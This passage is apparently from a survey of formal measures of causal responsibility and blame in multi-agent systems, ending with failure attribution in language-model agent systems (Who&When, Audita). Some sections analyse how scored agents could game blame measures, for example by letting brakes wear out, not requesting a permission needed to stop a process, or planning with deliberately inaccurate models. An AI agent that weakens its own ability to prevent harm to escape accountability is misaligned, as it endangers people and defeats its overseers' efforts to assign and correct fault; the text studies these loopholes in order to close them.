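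Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, apply definitions of this kind before anyone acts. They distinguish active, passive and contributive responsibility, which are roughly making an outcome happen, letting it happen and helping to make it happen. An agent that knows only part of the initial situation can check whether its plan might make it responsible for a bad outcome. Parker and colleagues prove that agents can coordinate using these checks. For example, a reviewer that wants to be sure it doesn't contribute to a faulty release has to reject. If all three reviewers follow this rule, no faulty release goes out, but if they can't tell which releases are faulty, no sound release goes out either.

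### Blameworthiness as a difference in probability

Naumov and Tao's strategies must guarantee that the outcome does not happen. Often an agent can only make it less likely, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure by how much. Suppose an agent does a when it could have done a′. Let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ after a) − Pr(φ after a′)),

where the probabilities come from interventions in the causal models that the agent thought possible. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is

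δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N.

Here c is the expected cost of an act, and N is larger than any of these costs. Blameworthiness is the largest value this takes across all alternatives a′. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

In another of their examples, six people will die if an agent does not pull a lever. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If he does nothing, δ is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five, so he bears no blame for those five deaths, which he could not have made less likely.

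Apart from the cost, this measure is very close to Dahl's M. In the earlier case where B and C each approve nine releases in ten, δ for A's approval is 0.18, the same as M. Taking the alternative with the largest result also resembles Cartwright's proposal to measure someone's power by the most effective act available to them.

Unlike the degree of responsibility, this measure can differ between a reviewer that could have rejected a release harmlessly and one that could have done so only by shutting down a hospital's network. If shutting down the network costs 90 more than approving, the second reviewer's blameworthiness falls from 0.18 to 0.018 when N is 100, but only to about 0.16 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and that the reduction is somewhat subjective.

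Like the degree of blame, the result depends on the agent's beliefs. If A wrongly thinks that B and C have split, δ is 1 even if both approved, so A's blameworthiness is high although it had no power over the release.

### Dividing a group's blame

The measure goes wrong when each member of a group can say that the others would have done the damage anyway. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example in which 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish and does so too, and the fish die. Each one's choice made almost no difference to the probability that the fish would die, so each one's blameworthiness is close to 0.

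Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the blameworthiness of groups. They compare the actual probability of the outcome with its probability if the group had coordinated, and they reduce the difference according to how burdensome coordinating would have been. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing have a lot of blameworthiness, while fishermen who share no language have little, because they could hardly have reached an agreement.

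To divide a group's blame among its members, they use the Shapley value. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and give each agent whatever its arrival adds to the blameworthiness of the group so far. The agent's share is the average of these additions over all possible orders. If v(G) is the blameworthiness of group G and there are n agents, then

share of i = Σ [|G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n!] × [v(G with i) − v(G)],

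where the sum covers every group G that does not include i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of G come before i.

Suppose that all three reviewers approve a faulty release, and that none of them would have rejected it without an agreement to do so. Let N be 100. A and B share a message channel, so an agreement between them would have cost 20, while an agreement between either of them and C would have cost 60. No reviewer could have stopped the release alone, so the blameworthiness of each as a group of one is 0. The blameworthiness of A and B together is 0.8, and that of either of them with C is 0.4. For all three it is 0.8, because A and B could have stopped the release without C.

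| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The shares add up to 0.8. C gets less than half as much as A or B, although all three voted the same way, because C was harder to reach. This seems fair if C had no control over being harder to reach, but less fair if C had refused to join the channel.

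A member's share of the blame can also rise when the group's blameworthiness falls. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven, where a bill that everyone thinks should pass needs four votes and gets only two. Members could have pressured one another to vote yes, at a cost. Using the beliefs of one member who voted no, Friedenberg and Halpern calculate a blameworthiness of 0.390 for the whole committee and 0.073 for her. If she had thought pressure was less effective, the committee's figure would fall to 0.317 but hers would rise to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the group can do less. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, since she could have pressured the others.

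Friedenberg and Halpern don't need the assumption about combined games that led Braham and van Hees to reject the Shapley value. They rely on Young's proof that the Shapley value is the only division with three other properties. The shares add up to the whole group's blame, they don't depend on the agents' names, and an agent that contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another gets at least as large a share in the first. The first property is the most open to doubt. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and cannot be divided among them.

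### Forward and backward responsibility in games

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, cover several rounds of action with a game tree, which branches wherever an agent or chance makes a choice. They define three kinds of responsibility for an event E:

- A group has forward responsibility if it has a strategy that guarantees from the start that E will not happen.
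- It has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point in what actually happened, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- It has causal backward responsibility if a different strategy would have avoided E, with everyone else's strategies held fixed.

In each case the group must also be minimal, and its members share what they know. An agent's score is its Shapley value in a game where a group gets 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise.

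Their version of the case of the loaded gun that nobody fired shows how the scores can change after the event. Beforehand, guaranteeing that the prisoner survives requires the third guard, who has his own gun, and either the first, who can load the other gun, or the second, who can fire it. The forward scores are therefore 2/3 for the third guard and 1/6 for each of the others. The third guard then shoots, knowing that the second has not fired. At that point he could have saved the prisoner alone, so his strategic backward score is 1 and the others' are 0.

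Chockler and Halpern's method, which scores each guard by the size of the smallest responsible group he belongs to, would give all three a forward degree of 1/2, even though the third guard belongs to both groups. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) prefer the Shapley value because it takes all the groups into account.

For the three reviewers, who vote in secret, the scores are as follows:

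| Kind of responsibility | 3–0: A, B and C each | 2–1: A and B each | 2–1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Strategic backward | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Causal backward | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Only the causal score depends on how the reviewers voted, but if they voted openly, the strategic score would too. Suppose A approves, B rejects, and C sees both verdicts before approving. C knew that it could stop the release alone, while A and B could have guaranteed stopping it only by acting together. The strategic scores are then 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

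Baier and colleagues prove that causal backward responsibility is exactly the but-for test applied to minimal groups. Suzy and Billy therefore score 1/2 each for the broken bottle. Baier and colleagues object to holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, because nobody chose that. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot at the same person, and think we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. Their scores are right as a measure of who could have saved the bottle, since that would have taken both Suzy and Billy, but they don't identify whose rock broke it.

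### From game trees to running systems

Engineers often describe a machine or program as a transition system, which consists of its possible states and the moves between them. When a check finds a run that ends in failure, they want to know which states' choices were to blame. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, treat the states as players in a voting game. A group of states wins if different choices in those states would have prevented the failure while the choices in the other states on the run stayed the same.

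Their example is a railway with three switches. The first sends a train to the second or the third, and each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. Before a train runs, any two switches together can guarantee that it will arrive safely, so the forward score of each is 1/3, by the same count as for the three reviewers. Then a train goes through the first and second switches and onto the unfinished line. The second switch could have prevented the accident by itself. The first could have prevented it only if the third, which the train never reached, had sent the train to its destination.

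If we assume the worst about the third switch, the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we assume it would have helped, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The first switch's score triples because of an assumption about something that did not happen. Optimistic scores can be computed in polynomial time, but even deciding whether a state's pessimistic score is positive is NP-complete.

Any power index that weights groups only by their size can replace the Shapley value here. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players, so the pessimistic scores become 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to more than 1. Because a switch is not an agent, *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) assigns responsibility to the actors who control the states. In one example, Alice can route a train to a certain place alone, while Bob and Charlie have to cooperate to do the same, so each of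 them has less power than she does.

### When nobody knows the odds

In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) consider cases where an agent can't put probabilities on all the possibilities, which they call ambiguity. Their main concern is climate change, where scientists can give probabilities for some effects of emissions but can only list what might happen for others. Heitzig and Hiller measure responsibility by how much a choice raises the probability of a bad outcome, so the basic idea is again close to Dahl's. But they do not usually allow probabilities for what other agents will do, because they think that agents have free will and that an agent's guess about the others is no excuse.

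They want to prevent what they call "dodging", where an agent uses some calculation to escape responsibility. They think someone who shoots at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded should bear full responsibility, even if the gun turns out to be empty. The same goes for someone who throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another stone has already broken it. Someone who hesitates to rescue a stranger may bear some responsibility even if he gets a second chance and takes it, because he risked the stranger's death. So, unlike Naumov and Tao, they do not always require that the bad outcome happened or that the agent caused it.

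By this reasoning, reviewer A would presumably be fully responsible for approving a faulty release, because B and C might have split. Baier and colleagues also refuse to guess how the others will vote, but they hold no single reviewer strategically responsible in a secret vote, because B and C might both have approved. They require a strategy that works in every possible case, whereas Heitzig and Hiller require only that the choice matter in one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 0.18 lies between these two results, but it depends on probabilities that Heitzig and Hiller don't allow. Their reason for excluding these probabilities seems weaker if B and C are AI agents whose past votes are on record.

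Heitzig and Hiller tested several candidate measures against a list of desirable properties. Some version satisfied most of the properties, but no measure was clearly better than the others.

### Power inside the definition

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes forward-looking responsibility in terms of preclusive power, which seems right. Power has two halves, the power to preclude an outcome and the power to bring one about, and a group's power to bring about an outcome is its power to preclude the opposite. Replacing "power" with "forward responsibility" would give an exact definition, but the new term would still refer to what agents are able to do, so the change would rename the concept of power without reducing it to causes.

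Definitions based on what agents could have prevented answer questions that actual causation leaves open. Before anyone has voted, we can use them to identify who could stop a release. They count the president's ability to refuse, even if he never needs to use it, and they can include whether an agent knew how to prevent something. But they don't show what anyone did. After the 2–1 vote, C has the same strategic score as A and B, and we need the causal score to distinguish C, who voted against the release.

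Baier and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two kinds of judgment for agents who do not forget what they knew or did. A group has forward responsibility for an outcome if and only if, in every possible course of events that ends in that outcome, it contains a group with strategic backward responsibility, and no smaller group meets this condition. One can therefore work out a group's power to preclude an outcome from backward judgments, but this requires judging every way the outcome could have come about, including the ways that never occurred.

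## Responsibility when agents react to one another over time

The three reviewers voted once and in secret, so we could change one vote and hold the others fixed. Agents that work together for hours constantly react to one another, and an agent may affect an outcome mostly through how others respond, as the opinion leader does on Beisbart and Bovens's committee. An AI adviser may have a large effect on a system it never acts on directly, because people follow its advice.

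### Rerunning the past

Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic have studied such cases in two papers. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, scored agents for the policies they followed. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* they turned to single actions. The long name in that title refers to a standard model with five ingredients:

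- The state describes the situation at each step.
- Each agent gets an observation, which may reveal only part of the state.
- An agent's information state contains whatever it has seen or done that its decisions depend on.
- Its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.
- Chance affects how the state changes, what agents observe and which actions they pick.

These probabilities tell us what tends to happen after an action, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion. To answer that, Triantafyllou and his coauthors turn the model into a causal model by giving each variable an equation with its own chance factor:

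next state = f(state, all agents' actions, chance)

action = g(information state, chance)

Once we fix all the chance factors, only one course of events is possible. To run a counterfactual, we keep the chance factors of the actual run, replace one action with another, and recompute everything that follows, letting each agent apply its policy to what it would now have seen. For example, in a card game the deck stays in the same order, but the other players may respond differently.

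### An adviser and an engineer

Suppose an AI adviser recommends either releasing a software update (A = 1) or holding it back (A = 0). An engineer reads the recommendation and then releases the update (H = 1) or holds it (H = 0). A recommendation to release also switches off the automatic rollback, which would have shortened any outage. The update turns out to be faulty, and the outage in hours is

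Y = H × (6 + 4A).

The adviser recommends release, the engineer follows the advice, and the outage lasts 10 hours. If the engineer always follows advice, he would have held the update if the adviser had recommended holding it, and there would have been no outage. The total effect of the recommendation is therefore 10 hours of outage.

We find the part of the effect that runs through the engineer by letting him act as he would have after a recommendation to hold, while leaving the rollback switched off. There is then no outage, so this part is also 10 hours. This is an agent-specific effect, meaning one that passes only through chosen agents. We find the part that bypasses the engineer by leaving the rollback on and having him release anyway. The outage then lasts 6 hours instead of 10, so this part is 4 hours.

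The two parts add up to 14 hours, although the total effect is only 10. Four of the hours need both the release and the missing rollback, so both calculations count them. The Shapley value, with the two routes as players, is one way to divide the total. Changing the engineer's response first removes 10 hours, and restoring the rollback then removes nothing more. Restoring the rollback first removes 4 hours, and changing the engineer's response then removes the other 6. Averaging over the two orders gives 8 hours for the route through the engineer and 2 hours for the route around him.

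These numbers measure parts of the effect of the adviser's action. We can't use them to divide responsibility between the adviser and the engineer, who could have prevented the outage by ignoring the advice. Each action was a but-for cause of the outage, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

If the engineer had been determined to release the update whatever the adviser said, the adviser's total effect would fall to 4 hours, and the part that passes through the engineer would fall to 0. The adviser would then be a cause only of the outage's length, not of the outage itself. The adviser's action and everything in the log could still be exactly the same. The adviser's score depends on the engineer's policy because how much the adviser could bring about depended on it.

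### Causes and other agents' reactions

The definitions of actual cause above can give strange results when agents react. Triantafyllou and his coauthors imagine an assassin who has two chances to poison a glass of water and whose policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would then have used his second chance. Only changing both actions satisfies the but-for test, so his inaction at the second chance counts as part of the cause of death.

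The 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second action fixed, but it gives the wrong result in another case. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in his wine. He chooses the water, and an assassin who is watching puts poison in the wine. If we hold the assassin's action fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But if he had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died. Ranking situations by normality doesn't help, because then nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the poisoning.

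Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, with everyone else free to react. An action in that set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed history. Otherwise, it belongs only to the contingency. In the first story, the assassin would have found unpoisoned water at his second chance, so only the first poisoning is a cause. In the second story, the poisoning is a cause and the bodyguard's choice is not.

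This brings causation closer to power, since an agent no longer counts as a cause merely because we held another agent's reaction fixed. But like Baier and colleagues' causal score, it treats Suzy and Billy alike if they throw without seeing each other, because a contingency here can contain only actions, so it can't include the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

Triantafyllou and his coauthors also revise the degree of responsibility. The score for the 2015 version falls as the contingency grows. It gives 1/2 to an assassin who would have poisoned the water again at his second chance and 1 to an assassin who would not have tried again, so the more determined killer gets the lower score. Triantafyllou and his coauthors remove this advantage by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives both assassins 1. They also average the score over all the causes of the outcome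 instead of using the cause that gives the highest score. The adviser and the engineer who follows it then get 1/2 each, because there are two causes and each agent appears in one.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* uses simulations of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards to win prizes, to see how often the definitions disagree. Two agents with fixed rules played as a team against two opponents who chose partly at random. For each deck size from four to eight, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the actions that caused the failure.

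The outcome of even a simple game had many causes. In one game with five cards, all four players matched their cards to the prize in every round, and the game was drawn 0–0. A search limited to combinations of up to four actions found 19 sets of a cause, a change and a contingency that would have led to a win. One agent had two other opening cards that could have led to a win, and its partner had three. As the responsibility score took more of these alternatives into account, most of the responsibility moved from the first agent to its partner.

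With six cards, the two agents took 12 actions in each game. In at least half the games, the 2015 version counted two or more actions as part of a cause even though the agent would have had different information in the changed history. The but-for test did this for three or more actions. Moving these actions to the contingency, or removing causes that included unnecessary actions, changed the agents' combined scores. The largest change in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but it can't show which definition is right, because the "errors" are departures from two properties that the researchers proposed themselves.

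### Blame for a policy

Triantafyllou and colleagues had earlier taken a broader view, in which the outcome is how well a team does on average over many runs. The team's loss is the difference between the best return it could have achieved and the return it actually expects, where the return is a sum of rewards that counts later ones for slightly less. For any group of agents, they calculate how much of this loss the group could recover by switching to its best policies while everyone else's policies stay the same. This number measures the group's power to improve the result. They then look for a way to turn these group figures into a blame score for each agent, and consider the following properties:

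- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole loss.
- Symmetry: two agents get the same score if they would add the same amount to every group.
- Invariance: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's score does not rise if it switches to a policy that does at least as well, given the others' policies.

They prove that no method has all four. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose once between 0, 1 and 2. The reward is 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0. It is 0 if both choose 0, and 0.9 in every other case.

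Two outcomes of this game show the conflict. Suppose the first agent chooses 0 and the second chooses 1. They get 0.9, so they lose 1.1. The second agent could recover all of this alone by choosing 2, and the first agent adds nothing to any group, so by invariance and efficiency their scores are 0 and 1.1. Now suppose both choose 1. They again lose 1.1, but neither can improve the result alone, so by symmetry and efficiency each scores 0.55. The first agent's switch from 0 to 1 left the reward unchanged but raised its score from 0 to 0.55, because the second agent could no longer recover the loss alone. This increase violates performance monotonicity.

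The Shapley value has the first three properties but not the last. The "marginal contribution", the amount of the loss an agent could recover alone, does have the last, but the scores can add up to more than the whole loss. As a compromise, they propose "average participation", which takes the amount each group could recover, splits it equally among the members who make a difference to some group, and averages the results over all groups. This method has weaker versions of efficiency and performance monotonicity.

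We can apply all three methods to the adviser and the engineer on nights when the update is faulty, counting each hour of outage as a loss of 1.

| Method | Engineer follows advice: adviser, engineer | Engineer always releases: adviser, engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 10, 10 | 4, 10 |
| Shapley value | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Average participation | 5, 5 | 3, 5 |

The marginal contributions add up to 20 and 14 hours, although only 10 were lost. When the engineer ignores advice, average participation leaves 2 of the 10 hours unassigned.

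Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two simulations. In the first, one agent steered across a grid of 64 cells, and a second agent could override it. There was a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.5 for entering the worst cells, and a penalty of 0.05 for each override. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first agent's behaviour, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the second agent the least blame when its model was correct. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, so an agent trying to minimise its blame under either would have a reason to plan with an inaccurate model.

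In the second simulation, four agents moved through a graph with an upper and a lower level. They earned a reward at each step if enough of them were on the lower level, but all four always chose the upper one. When one agent on the lower level was enough, the marginal contributions added up to more than the total loss. When the team needed at least two, no agent could improve the result alone, so all the marginal contributions were 0, while the Banzhaf scores added up to more than the loss. The Shapley values always added up to exactly the loss. Average participation assigned less blame the more coordination the task required.

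All these scores measure what agents could have achieved, whether or not they broke any rules. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with a road accident. One driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash, while the other would probably have avoided it by breaking the speed limit. Their approach puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. This seems wrong as a judgment of fault, though it may fairly describe who had the power to avoid the crash.

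### Agents that expect to be scored

Agents may change their behaviour if they know how they will be scored. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib study this with two self-driving vehicles that approach a snowy junction and crash if neither stops. When braking, the first vehicle fails to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time.

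For each group of agents, Mu and Najib calculate the lowest probability of a crash that the other agents could achieve while the group keeps to its strategies. Suppose neither vehicle brakes. With both strategies fixed, the probability of a crash is 1. If we fix only the first vehicle's strategy, the second can brake and reduce it to 0.6. If we fix only the second's, the first can reduce it to 0.2. If we fix neither, both can brake, and it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The Shapley value then gives:

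first vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The scores add up to 0.88 because nobody could have removed the remaining 0.12 chance of a crash. Both vehicles did the same thing, but the first has the higher score because its brakes work better and it could have done more to prevent the crash. If the second vehicle's brakes never failed, the scores would be 0.4 and 0.6. The scores depend only on strategies and probabilities, so they are the same whether or not the vehicles crash.

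Mu and Najib then suppose that each agent maximises its expected payoff minus λ times its responsibility score, where λ sets the size of the penalty. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, and show how to compute one when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states. Their example gives braking probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625, but these are unreliable because the formulas behind them make a crash impossible when neither vehicle brakes, whereas their earlier example makes it certain.

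A simpler calculation with the original probabilities shows how the penalty can work. Suppose the time a vehicle saves by not braking is worth 1, and each vehicle loses 5 in a crash. The first vehicle will brake whatever the other does. Given that, the second raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.2 by not braking. This adds 0.4 to its expected loss, which is less than the 1 it gains, so it doesn't brake. Its responsibility score is 0.08. If λ is 10, the penalty adds another 0.8, bringing the expected loss from not braking to 1.2. This is more than the gain, so the second vehicle brakes too, and the probability of a crash falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

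But the second vehicle can also let its brakes wear out before it reaches the junction. If it can't stop, nothing it does there makes a difference, so its score is 0. It gains 1 from the time saved and loses an expected 1 from crashes, so its net payoff is 0, compared with −0.6 at best with working brakes. An agent that expects to be scored on what it could have prevented can gain by making itself less able to prevent anything. Here, doing so raises the probability of a crash back to 0.2.

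We can close this loophole by starting the model earlier, so that maintaining the brakes is one of the vehicle's choices. The vehicle's score for arriving without brakes is then 0.08, the same as for not using them, and its payoff falls to −0.8. AI agents could exploit a similar loophole, for example by not requesting a permission they would need to stop a process. A score that starts from the moment of the accident would miss these earlier choices.

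Agents would presumably have a similar incentive to keep their policies hard to predict if blame were assigned cautiously under uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a rule that never blames an agent more than it would deserve if we knew everyone's policies. The rule therefore has to use the lowest score compatible with what we do know. In their simulations, total blame fell as uncertainty grew, and they warn that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

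### Assumptions behind the counterfactuals

A counterfactual run needs the chance factors of the actual run, and the record may not determine them. Suppose the engineer releases an update 60% of the time after a recommendation to release it and 30% of the time after a recommendation to hold it. At least two accounts of his behaviour fit these figures:

- He follows the advice 30% of the time, releases regardless 30% of the time, and holds regardless 40% of the time.
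- He follows the advice 60% of the time, does the opposite 30% of the time, and holds regardless 10% of the time.

The adviser recommended release and he released the update. On the first account, he would have held it with probability 1/2 if the adviser had recommended holding it, and the expected total effect of the recommendation is 7 hours. On the second account, he would certainly have held it, and the effect is 10 hours. We can't tell which account is right by collecting more data on how often he releases updates, because on each occasion we see his response to only one recommendation.

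In the Goofspiel experiments, the researchers dealt with this by using Gumbel-Max models, a class of models that rules out certain counterintuitive counterfactuals. In the engineer's case, such a model would rule out his doing the opposite of what the adviser says, and so would give 7 hours. This choice is reasonable, but it is still an assumption. The researchers also assumed that they knew all the chance factors and policies, and they say that removing this assumption is critical for practical use. A developer may at least be able to record the random numbers that an AI agent used, which nobody can do for an engineer.

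Fatemi and Gowda object to this approach because we can never observe a counterfactual or test our assumptions about it. Their own test is whether an event raises the lowest achievable probability of the outcome. This avoids the engineer's hidden chance factors, but it also ignores his habits. After the adviser recommends release, the engineer could still hold the update, so the lowest achievable probability of an outage is still 0. By this test, the recommendation is not a cause of the outage, even if he has followed every recommendation for years. The recommendation can be a cause if we treat his habits as part of the environment instead of as choices.

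Most of the other methods assume that policies stay fixed when an action changes. This is plausible for a single action, since one recommendation won't change the engineer's habits. It is less plausible if an agent had followed a different policy all along. In the grid simulation, the second agent planned its overrides around what it expected the first to do. If the first agent had long behaved differently, the second would probably have learned to override it at different times. Likewise, the engineer would have been more sceptical of an adviser that had often been wrong. Calculations that hold the engineer's policy fixed leave out this slower kind of influence, which may be a large part of an adviser's power.

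Finally, the equations must not be circular. Mu and Najib note that Chockler and Halpern's framework relies on graphs without cycles. Suppose that the adviser and the engineer exchange messages for an hour, and the log records only their final positions. If each position copies the other, the equations hold whether both favour release or both favour holding. The context then doesn't determine what happened or what would have happened otherwise. Giving each message its own variable and time solves the problem, because each reply then depends only on earlier messages, but this requires a log that recorded the messages in order.

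## Applying the scores to records of AI agents

In a system of language-model agents, copies of one or more language models take roles such as planner, coder and checker, and pass text to one another. These systems often log their messages, so one can try to compute causes and scores from real records. When a system fails, its developers want to know which agent to fix. Most methods try to identify a single agent at fault, and only a few use the definitions of actual cause and degree of responsibility.

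### Naming one agent and one step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed to answer real-world questions. For each log, three experts identified the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made its "decisive error".

An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action turns the failure into a success. The steps before it stay the same, and the steps after it change "to ensure correctness". If several errors are decisive, the earliest one counts. This is a but-for test with a rule for picking one cause, and it handles overdetermination badly. Suppose our three reviewers approve a faulty release one after another, without seeing each other's verdicts. Correcting only one approval would not stop the release, so no error is decisive. If we also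 correct the steps after reviewer A's approval, all three reviewers reject the release, and A gets all the blame because A voted first.

The experts spent about 84 hours on the labelling, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and had to settle some disagreements by discussion. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids labelling failures afterwards by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails, which produced 12,326 failed runs. The inserted error is therefore a but-for cause of the failure, but it may not be the only one. If a checker could have caught the error, its failure to do so is also a but-for cause. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

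Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find which agent made the error, and at which step, by reading the log. The models read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Methods have become better at finding the step since then. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, repeated the three methods with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. Their best results were 51.1% for the agent and 33.7% for the step, although the two studies may have differed in other ways. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a small specialised system finds the step more accurately than language models do and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent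 Systems* (2026) claims better step accuracy than the other methods it tested, but finds that all of them are still much worse at naming the step than the agent. Part of this gap is unavoidable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may speak many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

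But reading logs better may not be enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. To find out, one has to change the supposed cause and run the system again.

### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen designed Audita to apply these scores to groups of agents that may include robots and human supervisors. It starts with a verified record in which each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, the system seals the latest messages with a code computed from all of them, so that anyone can detect later changes. Only messages that pass these checks count as evidence. The citations supply the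 links of the causal model, because an agent that cites a message is admitting to having acted on it.

The operator then defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita collects every verified message that leads to this outcome through a path of citations, and checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and contributed to the outcome. In the broken bottle example, Billy's throw would fail this check because his rock hit nothing.

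Next, Audita applies the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition and its associated score. Each agent gets the highest score of any cause that includes one of its messages. A failure to act, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required order to halt, can also be a cause.

Finally, Audita reruns the incident without the supposed cause, holding the same facts fixed. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin. Du and Chen say this shows that removing the cause would have averted the outcome. But for a release that all three reviewers approved, the rerun would show only that changing two approvals together would have stopped it. A's score of 1/2 would pass this test, although A could not have stopped the release alone.

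As in negligence law, Audita's verdict covers whether the agent had a duty and breached it, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. Audita does not treat the score as a measure of blame. It requires a breach of duty before assigning blame because, as Du and Chen prove, insiders with valid keys can make a rule-following agent a cause of harm.

Suppose each reviewer has a duty to read the test report before voting. A reads it carefully but misses the fault, B and C don't read it, and all three approve. Each scores 1/2, but only B and C are to blame. If the system had stopped counting at the second approval, without reaching C's, C would have breached its duty without contributing to the release. Unlike a method that names one culprit, Audita can report this.

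### Tests on maths problems and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of language-model agents that solved school maths problems. A planner set up the work, three solvers attempted it in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen generated three sets of 480 cases, inserting kinds of faults that are common in real systems.

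They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents in a factory with several robots, with structures based on 42 public records of robot accidents. It includes outcomes with two sufficient causes, preempted commands, failures to act and chains of commands. They tested 300 examples of each of the five main structures. They measured a method's error as the total difference between its scores and the correct ones.

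| Method | Error on maths problems | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita with duties | 0.170 | 0.000 |

Without information about duties, Audita did no better on the maths problems than changing one action at a time. Most of its advantage over the other methods therefore comes from the information about what each agent was supposed to do, rather than from the causal score. The correct scores also took duties into account, which put methods that weren't given the duties at a disadvantage. The Shapley value was more accurate than Audita on the smallest of the three models tested, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

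In 138 of the 145 failures on the maths problems, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator didn't do something that would have kept it out of the final answer. Du and Chen think the same pattern is common in Who&When. In 58.7% of its logs, an agent with a supervising role, such as a verifier, said nothing about the decisive error, and the label names a different agent as the one at fault.

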